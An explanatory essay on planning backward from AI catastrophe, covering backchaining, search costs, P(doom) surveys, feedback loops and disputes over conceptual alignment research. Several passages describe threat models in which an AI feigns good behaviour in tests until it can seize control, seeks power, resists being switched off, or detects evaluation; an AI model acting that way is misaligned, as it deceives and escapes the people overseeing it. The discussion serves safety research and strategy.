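# How working backward from AI catastrophe can lead to ungrounded plans and paralysis

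## What working backward from AI catastrophe means

Backchaining means planning backward from an outcome. The planner repeatedly asks what would have to come just before it, until the answer is something they can do now. Many people who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) choose their projects this way. They often start from a catastrophe they want to prevent, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and reason back to a piece of research, a law or a choice of career. The method runs into trouble when nobody can say specifically what success would be.

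### Planning backward and planning forward

Backward reasoning is an old technique in computer science. To prove a statement, a program looks for a rule that has the statement as its conclusion, then takes the rule's conditions as its new goals. It repeats this until every remaining goal matches a fact it has already stored. A human planner does much the same, but stops when every remaining goal is an action they can take or something they already have.

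Elizabeth, a writer on LessWrong (a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk), gives an everyday example of working backward. Someone wants to eat ice cream, which requires having ice cream in the house. They could drive to the store and buy some, but they have no car, so they cross out that step and order a delivery instead. Delivery takes money, which they earn from their job. Most importantly, the planner checks each step against what they actually have and replaces any step that fails.

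Forward-chaining starts instead from what the planner can do now and extends or improves it step by step. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Clearer paths and sharper ideas (with Lynette Bye)* (2021), host Spencer Greenberg pictures a walker who wants to reach the top of a distant mountain. The walker can work forward by looking at the nearby paths and taking one that points roughly the right way, or work backward by tracing a route on a map from the summit to where they stand. A walker who only ever takes the next uphill step can end up on a lower peak, and one who only studies the map can miss a good path nearby.

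Lynette Bye, the guest, is a productivity coach who defines backchaining using the goal of solving AI safety. She recommends combining the two directions by looking at the available options, then checking whether each one connects, step by step, to the goal. She also concedes that a chain back from a big, distant goal will often be tenuous, and that newcomers to a field mostly need to learn about it before they can fill in the links.

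Researchers also mix the two. Ethan Perez, of the AI company Anthropic, describes picking some projects "top down", from a problem he wants to solve to an approach that might help, and others "bottom up", from an interesting result to what it might be good for. He once woke with an idea for a question that might show whether a language model can tell that it is being tested. He tried it on some models, got an interesting response, and only then saw how to pursue the subject. He worked backward more when he studied how to make models resist deliberate attempts to trick them, because he expected real harm before long if nobody solved that problem.

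A commenter on the interview said the bottom-up approach leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that the disagreement probably depends partly on whether alignment research is short of good ideas or short of people to carry out the ideas it has. That seems right, and it means neither direction is better in general. Perez thinks a purely bottom-up approach suits junior researchers badly unless a mentor guides them toward sensible work.

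### Fake backchaining

People can also claim to have planned backward when they have not, which Elizabeth calls "fake backchaining". In its simplest form, someone picks an action, works forward to a way it could do some good, and then presents the result as though they had started from the good and worked back to the action. She doesn't object to the forward reasoning itself. She mentions her own review of the literature on stimulants, which somebody suggested to her and for which she reasoned forward only as far as "make x-risk workers more effective" (x-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster). She could easily have written a backward story for the project, but it would have implied more thought than she had given it.

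In a subtler form, the plan looks like a backchain, but the planner doesn't look closely at the awkward steps. A person without a car writes "I drove to the store", then "I own a car", and carries on. Elizabeth's test for telling this apart from honest incompetence is to point out the flaw. An honest but clumsy planner is delighted to hear of an easier way to get ice cream. A fake backchainer gets angry, fails to understand the point, or nods and changes nothing, though she admits that people also respond to terrible advice in this last way, so the two are hard to distinguish. For novel independent work, she ranks fake backchaining below curiosity because curious people at least keep absorbing information. She also thinks most attempts to push people from curiosity into real backchaining produce the fake kind instead. These are one person's observations, offered without data, but the distinction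 is useful even without the ranking.

Fake backchaining is a different fault from the one that concerns critics of working backward from catastrophe. A planner can correct fake backchaining through candour, by admitting where the idea came from or looking at the missing car. The failures that concern the critics come from how the goal is described, so they can happen even to a planner who is candid, checks every link and welcomes correction. The two faults probably make each other worse. When nobody can say what success would look like, a bad link is harder to catch, and an invented chain is harder to tell from a genuine one.

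### Starting from a disaster

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the first organisations to work on it. Much of the dispute over working backward concerns MIRI's research and the outlook of people close to it.

Researchers in the field often begin from a threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In outline, the oldest is that developers build a system that plans better than people do, but they cannot specify its goal exactly, so it ends up with a slightly different one. Nearly any large goal is easier to reach if the system has more power and nobody can switch it off, so the system behaves well in every test until it is strong enough to take control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described a slower route.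 People set AI systems to work on easily measured targets that stand in for what they care about. As the systems get better at hitting those targets, the gap between target and purpose grows until society can no longer correct it. Some researchers doubt that this is a separate threat, because they think the gap would stay correctable unless the AI systems were also seeking power.

Where backward reasoning leads depends on the threat model. A researcher who fears the first story may look inside models for hidden goals, while one who fears the second may try to improve how people judge work they cannot easily measure. Bye, drawing on her coaching, similarly observes that people speak of "getting into" AI safety as though it were one thing, when it contains several very different research agendas. Which of them is worth joining, she notes, depends on what one thinks would go wrong.

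A planner can also start from a described future in which AI has gone well and ask what brought it about. *Defusing AGI danger*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this approach with starting from a catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The post uses "backchaining" only for reasoning from the good future, but the wider sense of the word covers both approaches, since both begin at an end state and finish with a task for today.

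The argument for working backward from catastrophe is that people can be more specific about what they expect to happen than about what they hope for. The post uses an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, who argues, in outline, that people will build AGI, that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scope goals, and that those goals will differ from human ones. The next step is to find the claim that is easiest to break. Economic incentives make the first one hard to break, so the post concentrates on the others. This produces six research questions, including why training would reinforce goal-directed behaviour, whether developers could stop an AI system's goals from growing in scope, and whether any simple goals would be safe to give it. Several of the six correspond to work already under way.

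Working backward from catastrophe has a large practical advantage, because blocking one step is enough to prevent the catastrophe if the story of how it happens is complete, while a plan for reaching a good future needs every step to succeed. But blocking that step prevents only the catastrophe in that story. If AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways and a researcher blocks one, nine are left, along with any that nobody has thought of. *Defusing AGI danger* concedes this, comparing it to checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug, which is only a little evidence that the program works. The story may also be wrong, in which case the researcher has worked to prevent something that was never going to happen.

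The value of blocking particular disasters depends on how likely disaster is by default. If AI will probably go well unless some identifiable thing goes wrong, most of the work is finding and fixing it, as it is for engineers who study how an airliner might fail. But if AI will probably go badly unless somebody discovers how to make it go well, fixing one fault at a time achieves little, and the planner needs a description of the good outcome.

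### P(doom)

People in the field express this default pessimism or optimism as P(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Published figures range from zero (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9 per cent or more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Yudkowsky's is over 95 per cent.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers to that wording was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority of much higher answers pulled the average up. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence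 at 10%* (2026) notes. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, which suggests that such events attract people who already think the risk is high.

The figure also depends on how doom is defined and what the question assumes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 2 per cent if it is slow. Neither number is comparable with the 5 per cent from 2023, because only the 2023 survey's definition of doom includes a world in which people live on but have permanently lost control.

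### What would count as success

The same vagueness causes more trouble for a planner than for a forecaster. A success condition describes the intended outcome specifically enough that one can tell whether it has been reached. Suppose the goal is to give a presentation that wins support for a project. The presentation needs slides and the slides need figures, so this morning's task is to get the figures. Each step is easy to work out because everyone knows what a finished presentation is.

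Working backward can still be useful when the goal is many steps away. The activist Aaron Swartz used the example of someone who wants a smaller American defence budget. A majority in both houses of Congress would have to vote for it, and the president would have to sign it. The politicians would need a reason to do so, which people they trust might be able to give them. There are many steps, and several are guesses, but anyone can check next year whether the budget shrank.

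"AI does not cause a catastrophe" is a different kind of goal. It is never achieved on a particular day, because a disaster that has not happened yet could still happen later. It is also compatible with very different futures, including one where governments stop the development of advanced AI, one where engineers learn to control it, and one where it turns out to be less dangerous than people feared. The events just before each would be different. Forecasters can add a death toll and a date to the definition, which makes a question like the Forecasting Research Institute's clear enough to settle in 2100. This is little help to planners, because it would show at the end of the century whether the world had avoided one sort of disaster, but not what to do beforehand or whether the work was going well.

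Four failures can follow, and each has its own route back to the unclear goal:

- The plan may never reach a first step, because "what has to come just before?" has no definite answer, or far too many, when the end state is vague. This is planning paralysis.
- The research may get no feedback, because people who cannot recognise success cannot easily tell whether a result has brought it nearer.
- The plan may depend on an unlikely future, because a planner who sees no clear way to succeed in the course of events they think most likely (their "mainline") may assume some lucky development that supplies one.
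- The planner may lose the will to act, because where averting the whole catastrophe is the only success anyone can name, every available action looks too small to matter. This is motivational paralysis.

A plan is ungrounded when its link to the present world or to the intended outcome rests on untested assumptions. Plans tend to become ungrounded when they lack feedback or rely on a lucky future.

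A plan can have one of these faults without the others. A mathematician who proves theorems about idealised agents may stay busy and cheerful without ever learning whether the theorems apply to any AI system that people build. A campaigner for an international treaty may hear back from officials every week, though the campaign may depend on an unlikely change of government. Someone with a well-chosen experiment that is quick to run and easy to interpret may never start it because they put P(doom) at 95 per cent and cannot see what difference the result would make.

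## Why an unclear goal can leave a plan without a first step

Planning paralysis is a failure to act because reasoning has not identified an action worth taking. It can affect even careful, energetic people, because the search they are attempting causes it. Computer scientists have worked out how much effort a search can save by starting from the goal, and what the searcher must know about the goal to save that effort.

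### What a clear goal saves

If every junction in a maze offers b ways onward and the exit is d junctions away, someone who knows only their current position may have to try about b^d paths to find it. With ten ways onward at each junction and six junctions, that is 10^6, or 1,000,000 paths.

Someone who also knows where the exit is can search from both ends. They trace every path three junctions forward from the start and three junctions back from the exit, then look for a place where the two sets meet. Each half ends at about b^(d/2) junctions, so the total is about 2·b^(d/2), which in this maze is 2,000. The sum in *Solving problems by searching*, a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, also includes the junctions passed along the way (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 from each end), which makes 2,222. Counted the same way, the one-way search passes 1,111,111 junctions,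 still about 500 times as many.

The difference grows with distance. *Problem Solving using Search*, another set of lecture slides, from the University of Washington, describes a computer that examines a million positions a second, again with ten choices at each. If the goal is 16 steps away, a one-way search takes about 350 years. A search from both ends examines about 200 million positions, which takes the same computer less than four minutes.

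*More Sophisticated Search*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives two conditions for backward search. The program must be able to generate the goal states and, for any state, the states that could come just before it. In many applications it cannot easily do one or the other. The University of Washington slides give the example of checkmate, which a chess program can recognise, but too many positions count as checkmate for the program to start from them all. A program can merge several goals into one large goal and search back from the whole set, as the National University of Singapore slides suggest, but somebody still has to be able to list those goals.

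The goal "AI does not cause a catastrophe" is harder to plan from than checkmate. Chess players cannot list every checkmate, but they immediately agree on whether a position is one. Planners trying to avoid catastrophe cannot recognize success in the same way, so they have no definite end state to search backward from, and if they search forward instead, they don't know when to stop.

The figures overstate the problem for people, who dismiss most options at a glance instead of trying every path. Programs also need a way to narrow their options. According to the Washington slides, the searches described above are slow because they are "blind", and the remedy is to add knowledge of the particular problem, usually a rule for estimating which positions are promising. A planner with a distant, unclear goal needs such a rule too, but it is not obvious where they would get one.

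### Building general advantage

When a goal is unclear, one option is to build general advantage, meaning strengths that would be useful under many different endings. Davis Kingsley recommends this in *"Backchaining" in Strategy* (2018), a LessWrong post, for goals that are far in the future or depend on too many unknowns. He argues that people cannot build a reliable chain of steps that long. If they try, they have to pick one ending and one route to it, and they easily become committed to that route when a better one may exist. He accepts that working backward keeps effort directed at the objective and suits projects with fairly concrete goals, but he would leave it until the end is closer. Even while building general advantage, he adds, planners need a reasonable sense of where they are going.

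Kingsley's main example is chess. Good players spend the opening and the middle of the game collecting advantages, and start planning for a specific ending once they are far enough ahead. It would be absurd to begin a game by deciding to use a king and rook to checkmate the opponent's lone king on the left-hand edge of the board, and then to work back through the moves that would force it there.

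A commenter on the post gives a more serious example. Before the Second World War, the Imperial Japanese Navy expected a war with the United States to end in one great fleet battle, much as its victory at Tsushima in 1905 had settled the war with Russia. Japanese strategists worked backward from that battle to decide which types of ship to build. They assigned their submarines to wear down the American fleet beforehand, so they neglected attacks on American merchant shipping and did too little to protect their own. American planners had begun with similar ideas, but heavy losses at Pearl Harbor forced them to find another strategy, and they advanced across the Pacific island by island, accumulating small advantages. The commenter concedes that the United States also had far more industry.

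Other readers of the post were unconvinced. One asked why the chess player should aim for one specific checkmate when any checkmate would win. Kingsley answered that he wanted a parallel to overspecific war plans, such as winning through a fleet battle in a particular stretch of ocean. His answer narrows his claim to overly specific goals. A planner can still work backward from a broad goal without inventing details, as long as the goal rules some actions in and others out.

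Another reader thought the difficulty was the number of branches rather than the distance. A goal ten steps away, with only two possible events before each step, gives 2^10 or 1,024 backward paths. A goal three steps away, with fifty possibilities before each step, gives 125,000. The textbook similarly advises searching in whichever direction has fewer branches. Chess is bad for backward planning because there are many checkmates and many positions that can come before each one. Japan's situation was better, in this reader's sketch. If the aim was to stop Western powers from breaking up the empire, a planner could consider four options one at a time: persuade those powers diplomatically, deter them with a threat, defeat their armies on land or control the seas.

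I find this the most useful correction in the thread for AI.

In working backward from a safe outcome, the number of different situations that could come just before it matters more than the date of a possible catastrophe. A vague description of safety allows a great many of these situations. Making the goal more specific rules some of them out, even if it brings the goal no closer in time.

Planners can also work backward on several timescales at once. A commenter gives the example of a software founder who wants to sell the company for a certain sum. Working back from the sale, the founder decides to release a new version, then to fix a particular bug for that release, and then to add a few lines of code this afternoon. They don't plan next year's version in detail. *More Sophisticated Search* applies the same idea with "islands", places the path has to pass through. To get between rooms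 on different floors, a robot first finds its way to the lift, then to the right floor, then to the room. In the six-junction maze, two well-placed islands would divide the search into three legs of two junctions, leaving about 3 × 100 = 300 paths to search.

The saving disappears if the islands are in the wrong place, and the textbook warns that bad ones can make a problem impossible to solve. Someone working on AI risk might choose "reliable tools for detecting deception in models" or "a treaty that limits the largest training runs" as an island. Either is definite enough to plan toward. Whether the route to safety runs through it is a separate question, and an unclear goal makes it hard to answer. (Nearcasting, which plans for advanced AI arriving in a world much like today's, makes the question easier by assuming much of the answer.)

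The most damaging objection to Kingsley is that it's unclear how anyone can know what counts as an advantage without first working back from the goal. He answered that it is usually fairly obvious, that there are promising leads to follow even when the final goal is obscure, and that people should test early and often. He is right about chess, because players have finished millions of games and know which advantages tend to win. But even that knowledge comes partly from studying endings, which is how players know that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, despite being well ahead in pieces.

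Advanced AI has no such stock of finished games. One commenter points out that intuitions about general advantage are probably least reliable for technologies that nobody has developed yet. Money and technical skill are useful under most assumptions. A senior post at a leading AI company is less clearly useful, since it could give someone influence over safety or simply help the company move faster. The same commenter mentions the Tet Offensive of 1968. A strategist who measured advantage by battles won would have advised North Vietnam against the offensive, which was a military defeat but turned the American public against the war.

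The Japanese example is also weaker than it looks. A commenter suggests that the planners considered too few ways the war could go, a mistake that forward planners can also make, for example by thinking only about air power and forgetting the sea. American history supports this reading. Blank (2022) recounts in *What's Plan B?* that the US Navy's plan for a war with Japan also centred on a gunnery battle between battleships. The navy had a "just in case" strategy as well, and Blank credits that hedge with winning the war in the Pacific. Both navies had worked backward from the same kind of battle, so the method alone cannot explain why Japan's did so much worse.

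Japan's planners, too, had a clear picture of the battle, but they had no tested reason to think that winning it would produce an acceptable peace. Many historians hold that Japan entered the war with no realistic plan for ending it. The doctrine is therefore an example of an ungrounded plan rather than of paralysis, since it supplied plenty of first steps. A planner who cannot see which of many routes leads to the goal may commit to one too early or never start.

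### Starting from one story of danger

*Defusing AGI danger* offers a way to plan when the goal is unclear, and introduces it with the example of a bomb that is about to go off. The planner's task is to make sure nobody gets hurt. Working backward from that outcome, they think of defusing the bomb, realise they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class in bomb disposal. They have no time for a class, so the one way of succeeding they have fixed on gives them no action they can take.

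The post recommends asking why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer will reach zero, current will flow from the battery to the explosive, the blast will throw out pieces of metal, and the metal will hit people standing nearby with nothing in the way. The planner could now act on any of these links, for example by cutting the current, putting up a barrier or telling everyone to run.

"Nobody gets hurt" and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" are equally negative goals. Planning for the bomb is easier because people understand how bombs hurt people, so the planner can replace the vague goal with a specific mechanism. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. The post describes someone who fears that a ghost in the machine will rewrite its own code to remove its constraints, and so designs safeguards against AI systems that modify their own code. Those safeguards would address the fear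 but probably wouldn't make anyone safer, because the danger came from somewhere else.

Even a correct story of how disaster could happen may be only one of several. Suppose there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent. A researcher who completely blocks one route lowers it to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. The total falls by about 7 percentage points rather than 10 because, in some of the futures where the blocked route would have led to disaster, another route still does. Blocking the remaining routes lowers the total to 19 per cent, then 10, then zero, so each block reduces the risk by slightly more than the one before.

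For a pessimist, blocking the first route reduces the risk much less. If each of the four routes has an 80 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, blocking one lowers the total risk only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent.

The assumption that the disasters are independent also matters. If all four would happen in exactly the same futures, for example because each depends on AI systems that seek power, then the total risk is only 10 per cent and blocking one route does not reduce it. Removing the common cause would eliminate the whole risk. In a blog post on keeping many points of intervention in mind, tsvibt (2025) argues that varied interventions help and that sources of correlation indicate deeper places to intervene. A planner without a first step therefore has a practical reason to write out more than one story of danger, because the links the stories share are good candidates for the first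 project.

Readers of *Defusing AGI danger* also discussed how to divide effort between breaking such stories and describing a good outcome. Suppose a planner is 80 per cent confident that describing a good outcome is the better strategy. The post's writer was inclined to put all the effort there, just as someone guessing a series of random digits should always guess "1" if each digit has an 80 per cent chance of being "1". A commenter replied that research has diminishing returns. If each doubling of the hours spent on a strategy adds the same amount of value, the planner should choose x, the share of time spent describing a good outcome, to maximise 0.8·log(x) + 0.2·log(1 − x). The maximum is at x = 0.8, so the best division of time matches the probabilities. The exact split depends on that assumption about returns, but the exchange shows that a planner can start work without first settling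 which strategy is right.

### Starting from what people can do now

A planner can also avoid the problem by listing available actions before deciding on an end state. AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* proposes picking an actor, such as the United States government or an AI company, brainstorming the kinds of action it could take, and looking for creative plans within the list. This guarantees a first step, because every entry is something that somebody can do, but the step may not be a good one. To compare the entries, the planner still needs at least a rough idea of what they want to achieve.

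The list has become much longer over the past few years. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at Anthropic. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he names 39 projects he would like to see. They include training deceptive models to study how to detect deception, building classifiers that block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and preventing anyone from adding secret loyalties to a model during training. According to the episode's introduction, work on AI safety for years usually meant theorising about the problem or trying to persuade other people to care. Karnofsky thinks this has since reversed, and that most people haven't noticed how much well-defined work is available.

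He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, so readers have reason to be cautious when he recommends work at AI companies. They have less reason to doubt that the projects exist, since anyone can check the list. It is now hard to argue that someone with the right skills has nothing to do. But a project with a clear deliverable can still have an unclear connection to the larger goal. For example, a team can know that its classifier blocks 95 per cent of attacks without knowing whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

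### When nobody can tell help from harm

Another obstacle Karnofsky raises in the same interview is that a well-chosen action might make things worse. *Quotes*, an Effective Altruism Forum compilation of recent remarks about such backfire risks, reproduces part of the exchange. Karnofsky uses alignment research as his example because it seems so clearly good. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or it might partly succeed and leave everyone with a false sense of security. The host, Rob Wiblin, adds that a group of people might use better control over AI to seize power.

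Karnofsky also doubts that planners can get around this problem by keeping their options open, at least in politics. Giving a government the ability to act later may not be neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or what they will do with it. This is a problem for Kingsley's advice, because a chess player gets to use the advantage they build up, while an AI policy campaigner may spend years building up powers that somebody else uses for a different purpose.

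Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, describes a similar conflict in another interview quoted in the compilation. If only a few companies build the most advanced AI, it is easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them. But if they succeed, very few people will control a very powerful technology, and she thinks that has usually gone badly in the past.

Whether a policy helps can depend on a disputed estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy concentrating AI development reduces the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth of its original level and raises the risk of a power grab by one percentage point. If the two outcomes are equally bad and we ignore any overlap, the policy breaks even when the original risk of losing control is 10 per cent. It removes five points of risk if the original risk is 50 per cent, but only a hundredth of a point if it is 0.1 per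 cent, and it adds one point in either case. Wiblin says that similarly well-informed people give estimates ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent, so they could agree about everything the policy does and still disagree about whether it helps.

Wei Dai, another writer in the compilation, applies the worry to the choice of research problem. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until they are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may overlook them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. The argument assumes that leaders would wait for a solution. If a company would release the system anyway, solving the legible problem makes the release safer without making it happen sooner.

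In *Quotes*, the compiler therefore doubts that anyone can weigh an intervention's benefits against its harms precisely enough to call it good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary judgement. Ordinary uncertainty does not prevent such a judgement. Someone who thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm still has a reason to take it. But the compiler claims that planners often cannot justify the 60 per cent, partly because they have not thought of all the harms or benefits.

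If that is correct, it counts equally against doing nothing, so it does not support inaction as the safe choice. A researcher who stays out of the field also affects who gets hired, which ideas receive attention and how quickly AI systems reach the public, and cannot tell whether those effects are good. The planner is again paralyzed, this time because there are many possible first steps and no way to rank them.

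A clearer goal would settle part of the dispute. Karnofsky mentions that permanent human control could be a bad outcome because it would impose our present ideas on the future. Someone who believes that and someone who wants human control to last may agree on every prediction about a piece of alignment research and still disagree about whether it helps, so more evidence would not resolve their disagreement. Other backfire risks are matters of fact, and a planner can reduce some of them by starting small, asking people who are likely to object, and choosing actions that are easy to reverse.

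### Indecision, waiting and paralysis

Many people who have not started are indecisive rather than paralysed in this sense. Someone with three job offers may know roughly what each would achieve and still put off replying, because the offers are close or because choosing is unpleasant. A deadline will usually end the delay, and so will a coin toss, since little is lost if the options are nearly equal.

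Waiting can also be the right decision. Suppose a researcher has 24 months and two possible projects, only one of which will turn out to be useful, and each is equally likely to be that one. If they pick one now and stay with it, they can expect 12 useful months on average. If a colleague's experiment will show which project is useful in three months, waiting gives them 21. Waiting is better than picking blindly as long as the answer arrives within a year. Starting one project immediately and switching if necessary is better still, with an average of 22.5 useful months. Doing nothing in the meantime makes sense mainly when a false start would be harmful or hard to undo, as it might be with a public campaign or a new law.

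A good way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the person would need to learn before starting. The researcher can name the experiment, the date and what they will do after each result. The person with three offers will probably admit that they already know enough. Someone with planning paralysis cannot say what they are waiting for. They may say they need more clarity, but no finding would help them choose, because they haven't decided what the options are supposed to achieve. More time will help them only if they use it to make the goal more definite or to try something small enough that a mistake would do little damage.

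Motivational paralysis calls for a different remedy, since a better search would only give the person another action they don't take.

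## Research that gets no feedback from its subject

A researcher may publish steadily for ten years without being able to say whether any of the work has made a catastrophe less likely. They lack a feedback loop, in which the result of each attempt shows whether it worked and changes the next one. An archer has a very good feedback loop. If an arrow lands a foot to the left, they aim the next one further right.

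The archer can do this because there is a target. A reader of Raemon's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), a LessWrong post about training people to think better, points out that a feedback loop in the original sense needs a goal state, a way to check whether the system has reached it, and a way to change the system. No one can check whether the state "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has been reached. People who work backward from it therefore tend to aim for a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for the outcome they care about, such as a model's score on a test of honesty.

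Another reader of the post compares feedback loops by speed, noise and the amount of information they carry. High-speed trading gives quick results that are mostly noise. Forecasting gives fairly clean results, but often after months, and each one carries little information. Preventing extinction does badly on all three measures. The result may take decades to arrive, survivors may not know which projects (if any) saved them, and nobody could learn from a failure. Raemon ranks research on existential risk among the activities with the worst feedback.

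### What a test is worth

Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for making AI systems safer. Only one is sound, and the researcher can't tell which by examining them. If they pick one and spend a career on it, they have a one in ten chance of being right.

Now suppose the same researcher, with no more skill than before, has a reliable test that takes two weeks per idea. They try the ideas in random order and stop when one passes. The sound idea is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, so they need (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 tests on average, or eleven weeks.

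Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, one of them sound, and tests them one at a time in random order. A test that passes only the sound idea gives its first pass after 5.5 tests on average. Real tests also pass some unsound ideas. If three of the nine unsound ideas pass, the first pass comes after only 2.2 tests on average, but an idea that passes has just a one-in-four chance of being sound. That is still better than the one-in-ten chance it had before testing. Anyone who judges a line of research by how quickly it gets positive results will prefer the less accurate test.

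Repeating the test won't help if the same three unsound ideas pass every time, but a different test might. If it rules out two of those three and still passes the sound idea, the chance that a passing idea is sound rises to one in two.

### Proofs, experiments and colleagues

Alignment researchers can get feedback on their work without learning whether it applies to real AI systems. A theorist might prove that an idealised agent meeting certain conditions will never resist being switched off. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but somebody has to examine the systems companies train to find out whether any of them meet those conditions.

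Software can speed up the first kind of check. Proof assistants such as Lean verify each step of a proof mechanically, and one of Raemon's readers suggests teaching mathematics with them for that reason. A doctoral student in mathematics replies that they tried Lean for about a week, managed little more than one definition from their own area and gave up. Even a perfect proof assistant would not help the theorist answer the other question.

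A team that trains a model to be honest and then tests it on new questions learns something about a real system, but not what a far more capable successor will do, particularly one that can tell when people are testing it. Anthropic concedes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its statement of research strategy, that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

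An experiment's value depends on how much its results today would differ between those scenarios. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is extremely hard, and then sees a model behave well in a test. If good behaviour was 90 per cent likely whether alignment is hard or easy, the estimate stays at 30 per cent. If good behaviour was 90 per cent likely in the easy case but only 60 per cent likely in the hard case, the estimate falls to about 22 per cent.

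Colleagues' approval doesn't prove that a theorem is correct or relevant, though they can find mistakes, and a good objection may save a researcher a year of work. Raemon observes that the most respected people in alignment disagree about which parts of the problem will be hard, what counts as progress and sometimes what good thinking about it looks like. The feedback a researcher gets therefore depends heavily on whom they ask.

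### The case against purely conceptual research

Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and proof, without experiments on AI systems. Planning backward from a catastrophe often leads to this kind of research, because the AI system involved doesn't exist yet but theorists can still reason about it.

Anthropic objects that there are too many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and techniques for preventing failure to sort through "from the armchair alone". Theorists can easily focus on problems that never arise, or miss large ones that do. Anthropic still sees a role for theory and thinks good experiments often improve it, but it expects research grounded in experiments to matter most. For the same reason, it treats its own plans as short-term bets to revise as it learns more.

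Anthropic builds and sells AI models, and it argues in its statement that safety research needs access to the largest ones, so its view of research suits its business. The objection to armchair work doesn't depend on that argument, since someone could accept the objection and do all their experiments on small public models.

Long arguments also accumulate errors. If a conclusion rests on ten steps, each independently 90 per cent likely to be right, the argument holds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If an experiment confirms the first five steps, the figure rises to 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning on how AI systems will behave outside their training. He thinks many of the points are roughly right, but too loose to support conclusions several steps away.

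Christiano's more important disagreement is about whether researchers can get feedback at all. Yudkowsky argues that people must align the first dangerously powerful system correctly, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees, but he thinks researchers can learn from failures before then. They can build small models of alignment failures and see what fixes them, and they can set standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings. Similarly, engineers who have only one chance at a launch can still test the engines beforehand. He thinks the danger is that nothing forces a company to learn these lessons, since it can build profitable products without solving alignment.

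Defenders of conceptual work reply that it is too early to demand feedback. One of Raemon's readers argues that alignment is a young science, without agreed definitions of intelligence, agency or deception, and that its researchers must first find the right questions. Darwin began the voyage of the *Beagle* assuming that species were permanent, and testing his existing ideas would not have led him to consider that species change. On this view, researchers in a young science must stay confused for years while they pursue something they cannot yet explain to others, and pressure for clear objectives makes them settle for the nearest available formula.

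This is a good objection to demanding a score for every project, but a weaker defence of working without observations, because Darwin spent the voyage looking at animals, fossils and rocks. The same reader mentions that Darwin tried to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them. A second reader, who also worries about premature formulas, offers Michael Faraday as a counterexample, who had both excellent feedback and an excellent sense of which questions to ask. Neither man had a benchmark, but both worked directly with what they studied, which a theorist of future AI systems mostly can't do.

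Raemon argues that researchers should treat good feedback as something they have to invent. The post suggests that they practise on puzzles with clear answers and, separately, ask which skills the real work demands and whether any exercise could measure them. Raemon had tried this on a small scale for a couple of weeks and had no results to report. One critic suspected that such practice would mostly make people better at other easy problems.

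Critics and defenders of conceptual research also differ on how well people can judge it by reading it. Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking a piece of work is far easier than producing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less confident that this holds for alignment. They consider a future in which AI systems do much of the alignment research, and argue that this research includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results people find hard to assess. When a research programme finds no solution, its failure is at least obvious. They worry more about a programme whose results look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident in a system that isn't aligned. Human theorists can also make errors that go unnoticed, and a more persuasive theorist's errors may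 be harder to catch.

### The pull of measurable problems

The strongest reply to the critics is that feedback can itself send research in the wrong direction. If one problem gives results in two weeks and another gives none for years, ambitious people will work on the first, even if the second matters more. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people choose whatever is most tractable. Researchers in other fields routinely pick questions just within reach, but people chose alignment because it seemed important, with no guarantee that it could be solved. Christiano also thinks that some of alignment's highest-level questions will require unusual reliance on careful reasoning.

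Nate Soares of MIRI applies the point to particular research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some stage an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend to many areas it was never trained in, while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants, but people went on to invent birth control.

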